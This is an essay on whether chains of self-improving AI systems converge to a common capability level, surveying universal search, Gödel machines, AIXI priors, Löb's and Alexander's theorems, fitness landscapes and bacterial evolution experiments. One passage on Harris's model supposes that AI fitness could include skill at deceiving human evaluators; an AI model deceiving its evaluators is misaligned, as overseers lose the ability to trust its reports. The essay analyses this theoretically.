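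A chain could also find the best program without anyone knowing it. Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible, but it took 14 months to prove it. Nobody has a comparable way to prove that a program as complex as an AI system can't be improved. If a chain stopped improving, that alone would not show whether it had found the best program or was still far from it.

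## Looking for proofs that the starting system does not matter

Even if nobody can recognise the best program, a theorem might show that every chain using a certain method ends at the same level. Several results in computer science come close to showing this.

### Universal search

Leonid Levin's 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* announced a method that solves any search problem as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. A search problem here is one whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number.

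Levin search runs every possible program side by side and checks what they output. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes a simple schedule. The first program on a list of all programs gets half the computing time, the next gets a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on until one of them outputs a correct answer. Another schedule gives each program of l bits a share of 2^(−l), so that short programs get the most time. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains, the total time is then at most

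2^l × (t + v)

where l is the length of any program that solves the problem, t is its running time and v is the time needed to check its answer.

This looks like strong support for the convergence assumption. Suppose one chain has developed an excellent factoring program, while another has only Levin search. The chain with Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long to find and check an answer, however large the numbers are, and it needs no information about the other chain's program. Any chain can have the same guarantee, with another factor of two in the time, by spending half its time on Levin search and half on its own methods.

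The constant, 2^l, can make Levin search impractically slow. If the factoring program is 100 bits long, the length of about 12 characters of text, the constant is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If that program needs one second to find and check an answer, Levin search may need about three trillion times the age of the universe. Lloyd's ultimate laptop could complete the search for a 100-bit program that takes a billion steps, but it might need 94 billion years for a 200-bit program that takes the same number of steps.

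The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the starting system still matters. Suppose a chain has already collected routines that make up 80 of the 100 bits, and can call them while adding almost no length to the program. The remaining 20 bits slow its search by a factor of only about a million, compared with about 10³⁰ for a chain without those routines.

In his 2021 talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubted that the constants must be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people prove theorems, so he thinks brains must contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He asked whether there is a search algorithm that no other algorithm can beat tenfold, except on a finite number of inputs. If there is, any chains that found it would be within a factor of ten of each other on almost all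 search problems. That would be close to a common ceiling for this kind of task, though the chains would still have to find the algorithm.

Hutter reduced the multiplying factor to 5 with an algorithm that also searches for proofs. It looks for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time, and runs the one with the shortest proven time limit found so far. Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, but Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without such proofs. However, the proof search adds a fixed delay that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula allows a delay of more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

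Neither method fits the main task of a self-improving chain very well. Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, and there is no quick check for whether a new AI system is a better scientist than the old one. Hutter's algorithm needs an exact specification of the problem, and Hutter writes that his theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, applied universal search to self-improvement. A Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can rewrite any part of its own software, but does so only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which gives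 a score to possible futures. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to try out programs that write proofs.
2. It looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than continuing to search.
3. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

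Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem concerns step 3. It assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine adopts because of such a proof is globally optimal in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get caught in a local optimum by accepting the first small gain, because the comparison already includes every better rewrite it might find by waiting.

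This is much weaker than a guarantee of reaching the best possible design. Suppose a Gödel machine has 100 days left and earns 1 unit of reward a day. It finds a rewrite that earns 2 a day but ends the search for improvements. It can prove that no design earns more than 3 a day, and that its search would find no other useful rewrite for 60 days. Switching now earns 200 units, while waiting earns at most 60 + 40 × 3 = 180, so the machine switches and stays at 2 a day. Another machine has the same hardware and utility function but searches in a different order. It immediately finds a design that earns 3 a day and switches to it. The two machines end at different levels, even though both rewrites are globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

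Two Gödel machines can also differ permanently because they started with different axioms. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. If proving a faster algorithm correct requires an axiom that only one machine has, only that machine will ever adopt the algorithm. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that the other machine can't solve this by choosing better axioms later, because it may replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from the original ones.

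Even among provable improvements, the starting software affects how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's bound on the search time contains a factor of 1/P(w), where P(w) is the probability that the initial software assigns to the proof-writing program w. If there are ten equally likely instructions, a particular program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the search can take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program on its own.

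Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's benefit exists, humans can't do much either. I don't find this convincing. Engineers routinely adopt changes because they worked in tests.

### The invariance theorem

The strongest result in favour of independence is about prediction. It rests on the invariance theorem, which compares the Kolmogorov complexity of the same data on two reference machines. A reference machine is a universal computer, one that can run any program, together with its programming language. If U and V are two such machines, then for every string of data x,

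|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on U and V but not on x. The reason is that U can run any program written for V if a translator comes first, and the translator has a fixed length.

Suppose the translator in each direction is 20,000 bits long. The theorem is no use for a 100-bit string, because the possible difference is far larger than the string. For a gigabyte of incompressible data, the difference is at most 0.00025 percent of the data's length.

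Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal predictor. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts what comes next. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates the result that, when a deterministic program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the reference machine therefore changes this limit only by a constant.

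So two of these predictors can start with very different measures of how simple a pattern is, and each still makes only a finite number of mistakes. After its last mistake, each is right every time, so both provably reach the same final level. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and both predictors must receive the same data, including the correct answer after each guess, whatever they guessed. A system that acts in the world often doesn't receive the correct answer, because it observes only the results of the actions it chose.

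### Agents that never learn they were wrong

Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine matters for AIXI, which uses the same weighting of programs to choose actions. For any fixed way of behaving that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing, they choose a reference machine that gives a very short program to the hypothesis that the world is normal while the agent behaves this way, but that the agent will never get reward again if it does anything else. They call the resulting starting belief a dogmatic prior.

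While AIXI follows the rule, everything it sees fits this hypothesis exactly as well as it fits the ordinary view of the world, so its confidence in the hypothesis never changes. In one version of the construction, that confidence is about 99 percent. If the best possible reward is 1, AIXI then expects a reward of less than 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it follows the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

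Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. This is consistent with the result about Solomonoff's predictor, because AIXI may give the wrong answer even when it can predict the next bit. It does so because its prior implies that giving the right answer would end all future reward.

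The choice of reference machine affects the Legg-Hutter score just as badly:

- AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can if its reference machine differs from the one that the score uses.
- For any particular AIXI, there is a version of the score that puts it close to 0 and some other agent close to 1.
- For any policy that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", there is a version of the score on which that policy is almost the best possible.

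An obvious response is to allow only natural reference machines, but "natural" is hard to define. Requiring short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one could still allow a dogmatic machine. In the example with 99 percent confidence, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translating the other way takes more, but not much more if the dogma is simple. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. It also states that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

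A better reply is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter cite Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which sometimes acts just to learn about its environment. Its average performance over time approaches the best possible in every environment in a very broad class, whatever the reference machine. This is a proof that the starting point stops mattering, and it covers agents that act.

However, "the best possible" means the best from the agent's current situation. An agent that has destroyed its only telescope can still count as optimal if it does as well as possible without one. BayesExp also explores by taking actions that are, by its own estimates, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Two such agents might therefore both count as optimal even after one has permanently ruined its prospects. Leike and Hutter note that ordinary Bayesian agents approach optimal behaviour in a class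 of simpler environments where no mistake is permanent, provided they give enough weight to the distant future.

The problem could affect real chains, even though nobody is going to build AIXI. If the first system is almost certain that only neural networks are worth trying, and its successors inherit this view, none of them will run the experiments that could prove it wrong. Two chains that differ only in this belief could remain at different levels of capability, even with the same hardware and access to the same laboratories. Requiring every generation to spend some resources on ideas it considers unpromising would make this less likely.

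### How much information a closed chain can gain

Some critics of RSI argue that a program can't create a successor that contains more information than the program itself. *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post on the SL4 mailing list, gives this argument: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." Algorithmic complexity is another name for Kolmogorov complexity.

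The rule that a machine cannot have descendants more complex than itself is not strictly true. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc. A machine contains a model number and builds a copy of itself with the number increased by one, and each copy does the same. The chain contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many programs are as short as the shortest description of the first machine, so some descendants must be more complex than the first.

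The gain is tiny, though, because all that changes is a number. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, that self-improvement adds information only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generations. The idea fits in a sentence. To describe the nth program in a chain that gets nothing from outside, it is enough to describe the first program, give the number n, and add an instruction to run the chain for that many generations. Hegelich and colleagues derive a bound of this type:

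K(n) ≤ K(start) + 2 log₂ n + constant

Here K(n) is the information in the chain's whole history up to generation n, and K(start) is the information in the starting system and its rules for building successors. After a million generations, the logarithmic term is only about 40 bits.

If one chain starts with a billion bits of chemistry facts that another lacks, and neither gets outside data, a few dozen extra bits will not make up the difference.

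But Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a computation takes, so a small gain in information can come with a very large gain in capability. For example, a table of the first trillion digits of π contains very little information in this sense, because a short program can generate it. Yet a system that has the table can look up a digit at once, while a system without it may have to calculate for a long time. The exhaustive search that would play perfect chess also contains little information. In the discussion of *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a commenter grants that a machine can only build machines it could also simulate, but points out that the machine it builds may run much faster than the simulation.

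More information doesn't guarantee more capability either. A chain could add a million bits to its code by recording coin tosses without getting better at anything useful.

The bound also applies only to closed chains, which receive no data from outside. Through the logarithmic term alone, a closed chain would need about 2^500,000 generations to gain a million bits. A sensor could supply a million unpredictable bits in one second. AI developers use new data, run experiments and get feedback from users, so their chains aren't closed. For forecasters, Mahoney's bound matters mostly for proposals to let an AI improve itself in isolation. Even there, it limits knowledge of the world much more than skill at mathematics or programming.

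Cooperation among isolated chains doesn't help in the same way. Hegelich and colleagues note that a finite group of closed systems is itself a closed system, so the bound applies to the whole group. One chain can get information that another already has, but the group can't gain facts about the world that no member had access to.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A chain that requires proof, as a Gödel machine does, has a further problem. A system might try to prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable before handing over control, but the logician Martin Löb found a limit on such proofs in 1955. Let T be a set of axioms that includes arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P.

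If T could prove that everything it proves is true, then in particular it could prove the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Suppose an AI that reasons with T builds a successor that also reasons with T and may take any action it proves safe. To approve these actions in general, the AI would have to prove in advance that every action the successor proves safe really is safe. But it can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It therefore can't give a general approval that covers safety proofs it hasn't found itself. Yampolskiy lists this among the obstacles to RSI, because a system needs some such approval to verify that its modified versions still pursue the original goal.

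The AI can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. A system that reasons with T₅ can prove that T₄ is reliable, a system that reasons with T₄ can prove that T₃ is reliable, and so on down to T₀. A chain that starts at T₅ can therefore have five successors approved this way, and a chain that starts at T₁₀₀ can have 100. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, although it might run faster or have better data.

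### Alexander's theorem

Samuel Alexander's *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) proves that a similar decline affects a much wider class of idealised AIs. The title refers to a principle in Darwin's work that no organism can fertilise itself for endless generations.

The proof uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. The proof relies on the fact that no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. For example, a decreasing sequence that starts at ω must drop to a whole number at its first step. If that number is a billion, the sequence has at most a billion steps left.

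Alexander assigns ordinals to certain programs whose outputs are also programs. A program that stops without printing anything has value 0. A program that prints only that program has value 1, one that prints only the program with value 1 has value 2, and so on. In general, a program has a value if everything it prints has one, and its value is the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. A program that prints programs with values 0, 1, 2 and so on forever has value ω.

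An AI's score is the smallest ordinal above the values of all programs that it knows belong to this class. To score highly, an AI has to recognise very complicated programs as members. Alexander assumes that the AIs are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true, and that they know every logical consequence of what they know. Suppose that such an AI, X, builds another, Y, and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. The proof then goes like this:

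1. Imagine that someone asks Y to spend eternity listing every program that it knows belongs to the class.
2. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that would print exactly this list. It doesn't have to run P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list belongs to the class. It follows that P belongs to the class too, and X knows this.
4. P's value is the smallest ordinal above everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's score.
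5. X's score is above the value of every program that it knows belongs to the class, including P. X's score is therefore higher than Y's.

The score is an ordinal that falls at every step, and ordinals can't keep falling forever. So there is no infinite chain of truthful AIs in which each one builds the next and knows both its code and that it is truthful.

An AI can't avoid this limit by printing an exact copy of itself. If it knew that the copy was truthful, it would know the same about itself, but a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that such an AI can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

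The theorem doesn't show that capability in the ordinary sense must fall. Alexander acknowledges that Y may be faster than X and better at timed tasks. A chain could therefore get better at designing drugs or writing software for many generations while its score on this mathematical scale fell. The theorem does cast doubt on whether a chain could keep a complete guarantee of truthfulness forever and also keep everything its first member knew.

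The proof does not apply if two AIs collaborate on a successor, each writing part of it and keeping that code secret from the other, because neither knows the successor's full code. Both may still trust the result if they trust each other. But if a single AI built both of them and can work out the successor's code and truthfulness, the successor still scores below that AI. Collaboration therefore helps most when the chains have separate origins. If the chains then build all their successors together, they will share a final level, but only because they have become one chain.

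### Testing instead of proof

A developer can avoid the limits that Löb and Alexander found by accepting successors without proof. AI companies already do this. Existing large language models plainly aren't truthful in Alexander's sense. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. For example, if a new system completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, its developers can be about 95 percent confident, without knowing anything about its code, that it fails on less than 1 percent of such tasks.

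Testing also lets a chain adopt improvements that are real but unprovable, so differences in axioms needn't separate chains permanently. But the choice of tests can also separate them. Zhang and colleagues note that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on external benchmarks and on human-designed evaluation criteria. If one chain keeps whatever scores best at programming and another keeps whatever scores best at biology, each may reject the other's best successors. They could then end with different capabilities even if they began with the same model.

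## Finding out how a chain can get stuck below the limit

A chain that keeps every successor that tests better and rejects every one that tests worse can still stop far below the best design its hardware could run. Biologists have studied the same problem since the 1930s, when Sewall Wright described evolution as movement across a landscape. Each location is a possible genotype, and its height is how well organisms with that genotype survive and reproduce. For AI, each location is a design, and its height is the system's capability.

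### A small landscape

Suppose there are only nine designs, arranged in a row so that one change turns each design into its neighbour:

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 10 |

In each generation, the current system tries a neighbouring design and switches only if that design is better. A chain that starts at design 1 moves to 2 and then to 3, a local optimum, where it stops with a capability of 7 because designs 2 and 4 are both worse. It never reaches design 8, which has a capability of 12 and is where a chain that starts at design 6 ends after moving through 7.

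The basin of attraction of a peak is the set of starting points from which a chain can reach it by improvements alone. Designs 1, 2, 4 and 5 are in the basin of design 3, and designs 5, 6, 7 and 9 are in the basin of design 8. Design 5 is in both because a step in either direction is an improvement. Two identical systems that start there can end at capability levels of 7 and 12, depending on which neighbour each happens to try first.

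To get from design 3 to design 8, a chain would have to pass through designs with capabilities of 5 and 3. Yampolskiy says that people may want a self-improving system that is guaranteed never to become less intelligent, even temporarily, and that this may be impossible if the landscape has local maxima. A chain at design 3 would have to break such a guarantee to keep improving.

The convergence assumption holds on a landscape with only one peak. In the simulations of *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, all populations on a smooth landscape would eventually reach its single peak, and large populations would get there sooner. Convergence therefore depends heavily on how rugged the landscape is. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes ruggedness as how common local peaks and valleys are.

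Biologists have mapped a few real landscapes in detail. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers 15,673 variants of a short piece of DNA that a protein binds to. The height of each variant is how strongly the protein represses a gene when bound to it. Some high peaks could be reached from only one variant, and even the most accessible could be reached from only 8,231, or 52.5 percent. Basins can also overlap heavily. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, pairs of high peaks shared on average 48, 42 and 36 percent of variants in the three landscapes, so evolution could have ended at either peak from many starting points.

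*The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* used simulations to test how often evolution finds the highest peak under ten sets of rules for how RNA molecules fold. Each set was tested on 200 random landscapes, with 1,000 populations per landscape starting from random points. On average, more than 80 percent of populations reached the highest peak under three sets of rules, including the natural one. More than 70 percent did under three others, and the share was lower under the remaining four. These results show that the effect of the starting point can range from small to large within a single kind of system, depending on how changes in design translate into performance. The percentages themselves don't carry over to AI, whose designs are far more complicated than short molecules.

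### Hardware, tests and self-understanding

Manufacturers design most AI chips for the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Suppose another architecture would be three times as capable on chips made for it, but runs at a twentieth of its proper speed on the existing ones. Every test on the existing chips then favours the old architecture. To discover that the new one is better, someone has to pay for new chips before any evidence shows they are worth it. The more chips a chain already has for the old architecture, the more expensive it is to switch, so a chain's success could make this trap worse.

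A chain can also get stuck because its tests can no longer detect improvements. Suppose a new chess program wins 50.5 percent of its games against its predecessor, with no draws. In 10,000 games, luck typically shifts the result by half a percentage point, as much as the improvement itself. It takes about 40,000 games for the lead to be twice the typical effect of luck. If the next improvement is half as large, the same test takes 160,000 games. If improvements keep shrinking, a chain with a fixed testing budget will eventually be unable to distinguish them from luck. A chain with 100 times the budget could detect improvements a tenth as large.

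Playing more games won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Yampolskiy points out that changes to a general system usually improve some abilities and worsen others, and asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. A self-improving system would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he calls an unsolved problem. Without good tests, mistakes can lead to more mistakes. According to *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026), an AI that repeatedly builds on its own misleading output may become less likely to produce good algorithms for tasks that require specialist knowledge.

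The "Munchausen obstacle" is Yampolskiy's worry that a system might become too complex to understand itself. It is named after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel can't understand how its own brain works, and an AI might be in the same position, because understanding a more complex system may take exponentially more intelligence.

For example, suppose that each module a system adds to itself raises its capability by 10 but doubles the capability it needs to understand the whole system. With five modules, it has a capability of 50 and needs 32. With six, it has 60 and needs 64, so it can't understand itself well enough to add a seventh. If a tidier design also gains 10 from each module but raises the requirement by only half each time, the chain continues to 12 modules and a capability of 120. The second chain ends twice as high because its design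 is easier to understand.

But a chain that relies on tests may not need to understand itself completely, so the Munchausen obstacle is most serious for chains that also lack good tests.

A chain can also get stuck because of the method that produced its starting system. Chalmers gives the example of brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain. Beyond a certain point, a better emulation is only a more accurate copy of the same person. Further progress would require modifying the emulated brain or having emulated researchers find another method, which Chalmers thinks they might well do.

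### Harris's tree of programs

In a landscape model, a chain can return to an earlier program. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, argues that this is a poor description of programs that redesign themselves. A terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 different programs, so a chain would practically never return to an earlier one. He therefore places the programs on an infinite tree that branches in one direction only.

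Each program m produces program n with probability Qₙₘ, which depends only on the program and the computer it runs on. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness, fₘ. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the next generation is

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

If a program has a fitness of 2 and produces a good successor a quarter of the time and a bad one otherwise, each unit of the program leaves 0.5 units of the good successor and 1.5 units of the bad one.

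Nothing in this setup makes fitness rise. The tree could be a single line in which each program is worse than its parent, with fitness falling to zero. Harris therefore looks beyond a program's own fitness to that of its descendants. Let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit. The lineage exponent of n is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the average factor by which the lineage (all the descendants of n) multiplies per generation in the long run.

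Two lineages show how the exponent differs from fitness. In the steady lineage, programs always have a fitness of 1. In the slow starter, they have a fitness of 0.5 for ten generations and 2 from then on. After ten generations, the slow starter is about a thousandth as large as the steady lineage. It catches up after another ten, and 20 generations later it is about a million times as large. Its lineage exponent is 2, the same as if its programs had had a fitness of 2 from the start.

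Harris proves that the lineage exponent can't rise from a program to its descendants, so if m is a descendant of n, then gₘ ≤ gₙ. This is because all of m's descendants are also descendants of n. Apart from a delay of a few generations, n's lineage is always at least some fixed fraction of the size of m's, and a fixed fraction doesn't affect the long-run growth factor. If the growth factor doesn't converge, the same inequality holds for its upper and lower limits.

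Fitness can still rise, but no lineage can have a higher exponent than the starting program. Each new design either preserves its lineage's exponent or permanently lowers it, and a lineage whose exponent falls below the starting program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

### The binary tree

Harris illustrates this with a tree in which each program has two equally likely children. The starting program has a fitness of 1. Its children are better or worse by 1/2, its grandchildren differ from their parents by 1/4, the next generation by 1/8, and so on. Write 1 for a step to the better child and 0 for a step to the worse one:

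| Steps so far | Fitness | Level that the best descendants approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.625 | 1.75 |

In this tree, the lineage exponent equals the level in the last column. Only the branch that always takes the better step approaches 2, and no program reaches 2. A single 0 permanently lowers the highest level a branch can approach, and an early 0 lowers it more than a late one.

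A chain with one successor per generation takes a random path through this tree. Its final level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so it has only a 5 percent chance of ending above 1.9. If people instead run many programs and allocate computing power by fitness, descendants of the better first child make up 50, 75, 90 and 96 percent of the population in the first four generations. The same selection continues at every later step, so the population's fitness approaches 2.

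### Keeping what a chain has found

The binary tree is unusually well behaved, and Harris asks what would make fitness rise in general. His weaker condition, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a child at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run average growth factor is at least η times the maximum reachable fitness. If η is 10 percent and the maximum is 2, the average growth factor is guaranteed only to be at least 0.2.

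His counterexample has a main line of programs with a fitness of 1. With η at 50 percent, half of each main-line program's offspring continue the main line, and the rest start side branches. The starting fitness of these branches alternates between 0 in one generation and, say, 0.5 in the next. Half of each side program's offspring keep their parent's fitness, and the other half have a fitness of 0. Every program therefore satisfies the condition, but the population's average fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625 forever. The best program never disappears, but it produces too many poor offspring to take over.

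Biologists call a related effect survival of the flattest. Suppose organisms on a high, narrow peak have a fitness of 10, but only 30 percent of their offspring stay on the peak and the rest die. Organisms on a lower, broader peak have a fitness of 5, and 90 percent of their offspring stay there. The population on the narrow peak multiplies by 3 each generation and the one on the broad peak by 4.5, so the population on the lower peak eventually outnumbers the other. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. An AI population could lose its best design in the same way if that design were hard to pass on intact.

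His stronger condition, η-locking, prevents this. It requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies like it. A developer could approximate this by storing each version of a system and continuing to run some exact copies. Harris proves that under η-locking, if fitness is bounded, the population's average fitness converges to the maximum reachable value and almost all programs end up close to it.

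The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and η is 10 percent. Some reachable program must have a fitness above 1.95, so its locked copies multiply by more than 1.95 per generation. One group contains all locked programs with a fitness above 1.9, and the other contains everything else. The second group multiplies by at most 1.9. Any of its members with a fitness above 1.9 are unlocked and lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so they multiply within their own group by at most 1.8. The locked group therefore outgrows the rest by more than 2 percent per generation in the long run, and its share approaches 100 percent. The same argument works for any level below 2. But if fitness has no upper bound, programs with a fitness of zero can keep reappearing in large numbers.

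The maximum here is only the maximum *reachable* value, so this result doesn't prove the convergence assumption. A program is reachable if the starting program has some chance of eventually producing it through descendants that receive computing power. Suppose one population starts from the better first child in the binary tree and another from the worse one, and both satisfy η-locking. The first converges to 2 and the second to 1. Each has done as well as it could from its starting point, so the gap between them is permanent.

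Harris's definition of "reachable" also includes extremely improbable designs. He treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a design with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ always receives a tiny share of computing power, and its locked copies can eventually take over. A developer who runs a million systems would almost certainly never see that design.

Fitness also differs from capability, because it depends on what the people who allocate computing power reward. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and skill at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. With η-locking, both rise to their maximum reachable values. If deception instead used up resources that capability needed, the population could converge to the highest fitness and still stop below the most capable design it could reach.

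### An experiment with bacteria

Biologists have tested whether populations with different histories become equally fit. In 1988 Richard Lenski started a long-term evolution experiment, the LTEE, with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that came from a common ancestor and lived on glucose. For *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (1995), Travisano, Mongold and colleagues took one bacterium from each population after 2,000 generations and founded three new populations from it. They kept all 36 new populations on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations.

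The three copies of each founder made it possible to separate chance from history. Differences between populations with the same founder are due to chance, and any additional differences between populations with different founders are due to history. The founders had differed widely in how well they grew on maltose, but the populations descended from them ended with similar fitness. A separate experiment in the same paper gave the same result for fitness. Cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness, depended much more on history.

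The LTEE's website suggests that the populations reached similar fitness because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes, so different sets of changes can raise it by about as much. This gives some support to the convergence assumption, because an AI's overall capability resembles fitness, while particular features of its architecture are more like cell size.

But the bacteria were close relatives, only 2,000 generations from a common ancestor, and may all have started in the same basin. Similar fitness after 1,000 generations also doesn't show that they would end at similar levels. In the LTEE itself, fitness rose quickly for about 2,000 generations and then much more slowly over more than 50,000, according to *Bacterial Evolution in High-Osmolarity Environments*. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reported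 differences between populations and continued gains, so the slowdown did not mean that fitness had peaked.

A later experiment used more varied founders. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* started with four natural strains of *E. coli* and made three more versions of each by adding a beneficial mutation. Three copies of each of the 16 types evolved in each of four environments, for a total of 192 populations. After 2,000 generations, fitness depended on both the original strain and the added mutation. But fitness was measured relative to each population's own founder, and unequal gains can still lead to equal levels if the weaker strains gain more.

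The clearest case of a trap comes from an LTEE population that evolved the ability to feed on citrate. Lenski's team revived frozen samples from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. *Evolution loves history*, in The Scientist, reports that bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved the ability, while some later ones did, apparently because earlier mutations had made it possible. Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, conclude from many such studies that repeatable outcomes are common, but that selection is less able to make lineages converge the more they differ. If AI chains behave similarly, two companies' current language models are more likely to converge than two systems with nothing in common.

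### Ways to escape and when they fail

The simplest protection against local optima is to run many branches in parallel. If each branch has a 5 percent chance of reaching the highest peak, the chance that at least one reaches it is 64 percent with 20 independent branches and 99.4 percent with 100. Developers of AI agents already use branching to avoid local optima, as *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) and *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) both describe. The method fails if the branches aren't independent. A hundred copies of one model may all overlook the same idea, and adding branches doesn't help if the chance of success from their starting point is zero. More branches also leave less computing power for each one.

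A chain can also accept temporary losses. *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* found that medium-sized populations reached higher peaks than large ones in simulations of rugged landscapes. Selection in a large population removes even slightly harmful mutations, while a smaller population may keep some by luck and so cross a valley. But wide valleys are much harder to cross than narrow ones. If a chain accepts a worse successor one time in ten, it takes two downward steps in a row about once in 100 attempts, and ten in a row about once in 10 billion.

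Competition makes such losses harder to accept. The slow starter in the example above eventually overtook the steady lineage, but only after shrinking to a thousandth of its size. A company that started with 500 copies of each would probably have had no slow starters left when the improvement was due.

A chain stuck at design 3 can avoid the valley by copying design 8 from another chain. Branches in Harris's tree can't exchange or merge code, so his permanent gaps apply only to chains that don't learn from each other. In practice, secrecy may prevent copying, and partial copying can fail. Suppose a system has a capability of 7. A new memory system or a new training method alone would reduce it to 5, but both together would raise it to 12. A chain that borrows only one of them will drop to 5 and reject the change. Borrowing also can't help if all chains are stuck at the same point.

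Finally, a designer might foresee that a chain will get stuck. Evolution can't aim for a distant peak, but an engineer can work out that two changes will succeed together and make both at once. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping" and relied on it in his reply about local maxima. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) takes a similar view, based on practical work on computer systems, that the best designs rarely come from small changes to code and usually require several conceptual steps backed by experiments.

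Chalmers also argues that evolution is unlikely to have reached an upper limit of intelligence by chance when it produced people. This is a persuasive argument against a limit at the human level, but a much weaker one against limits far above it. He allows that some regions might be unreachable by climbing or leaping, and two chains could both far exceed human ability while only one could enter such a region.

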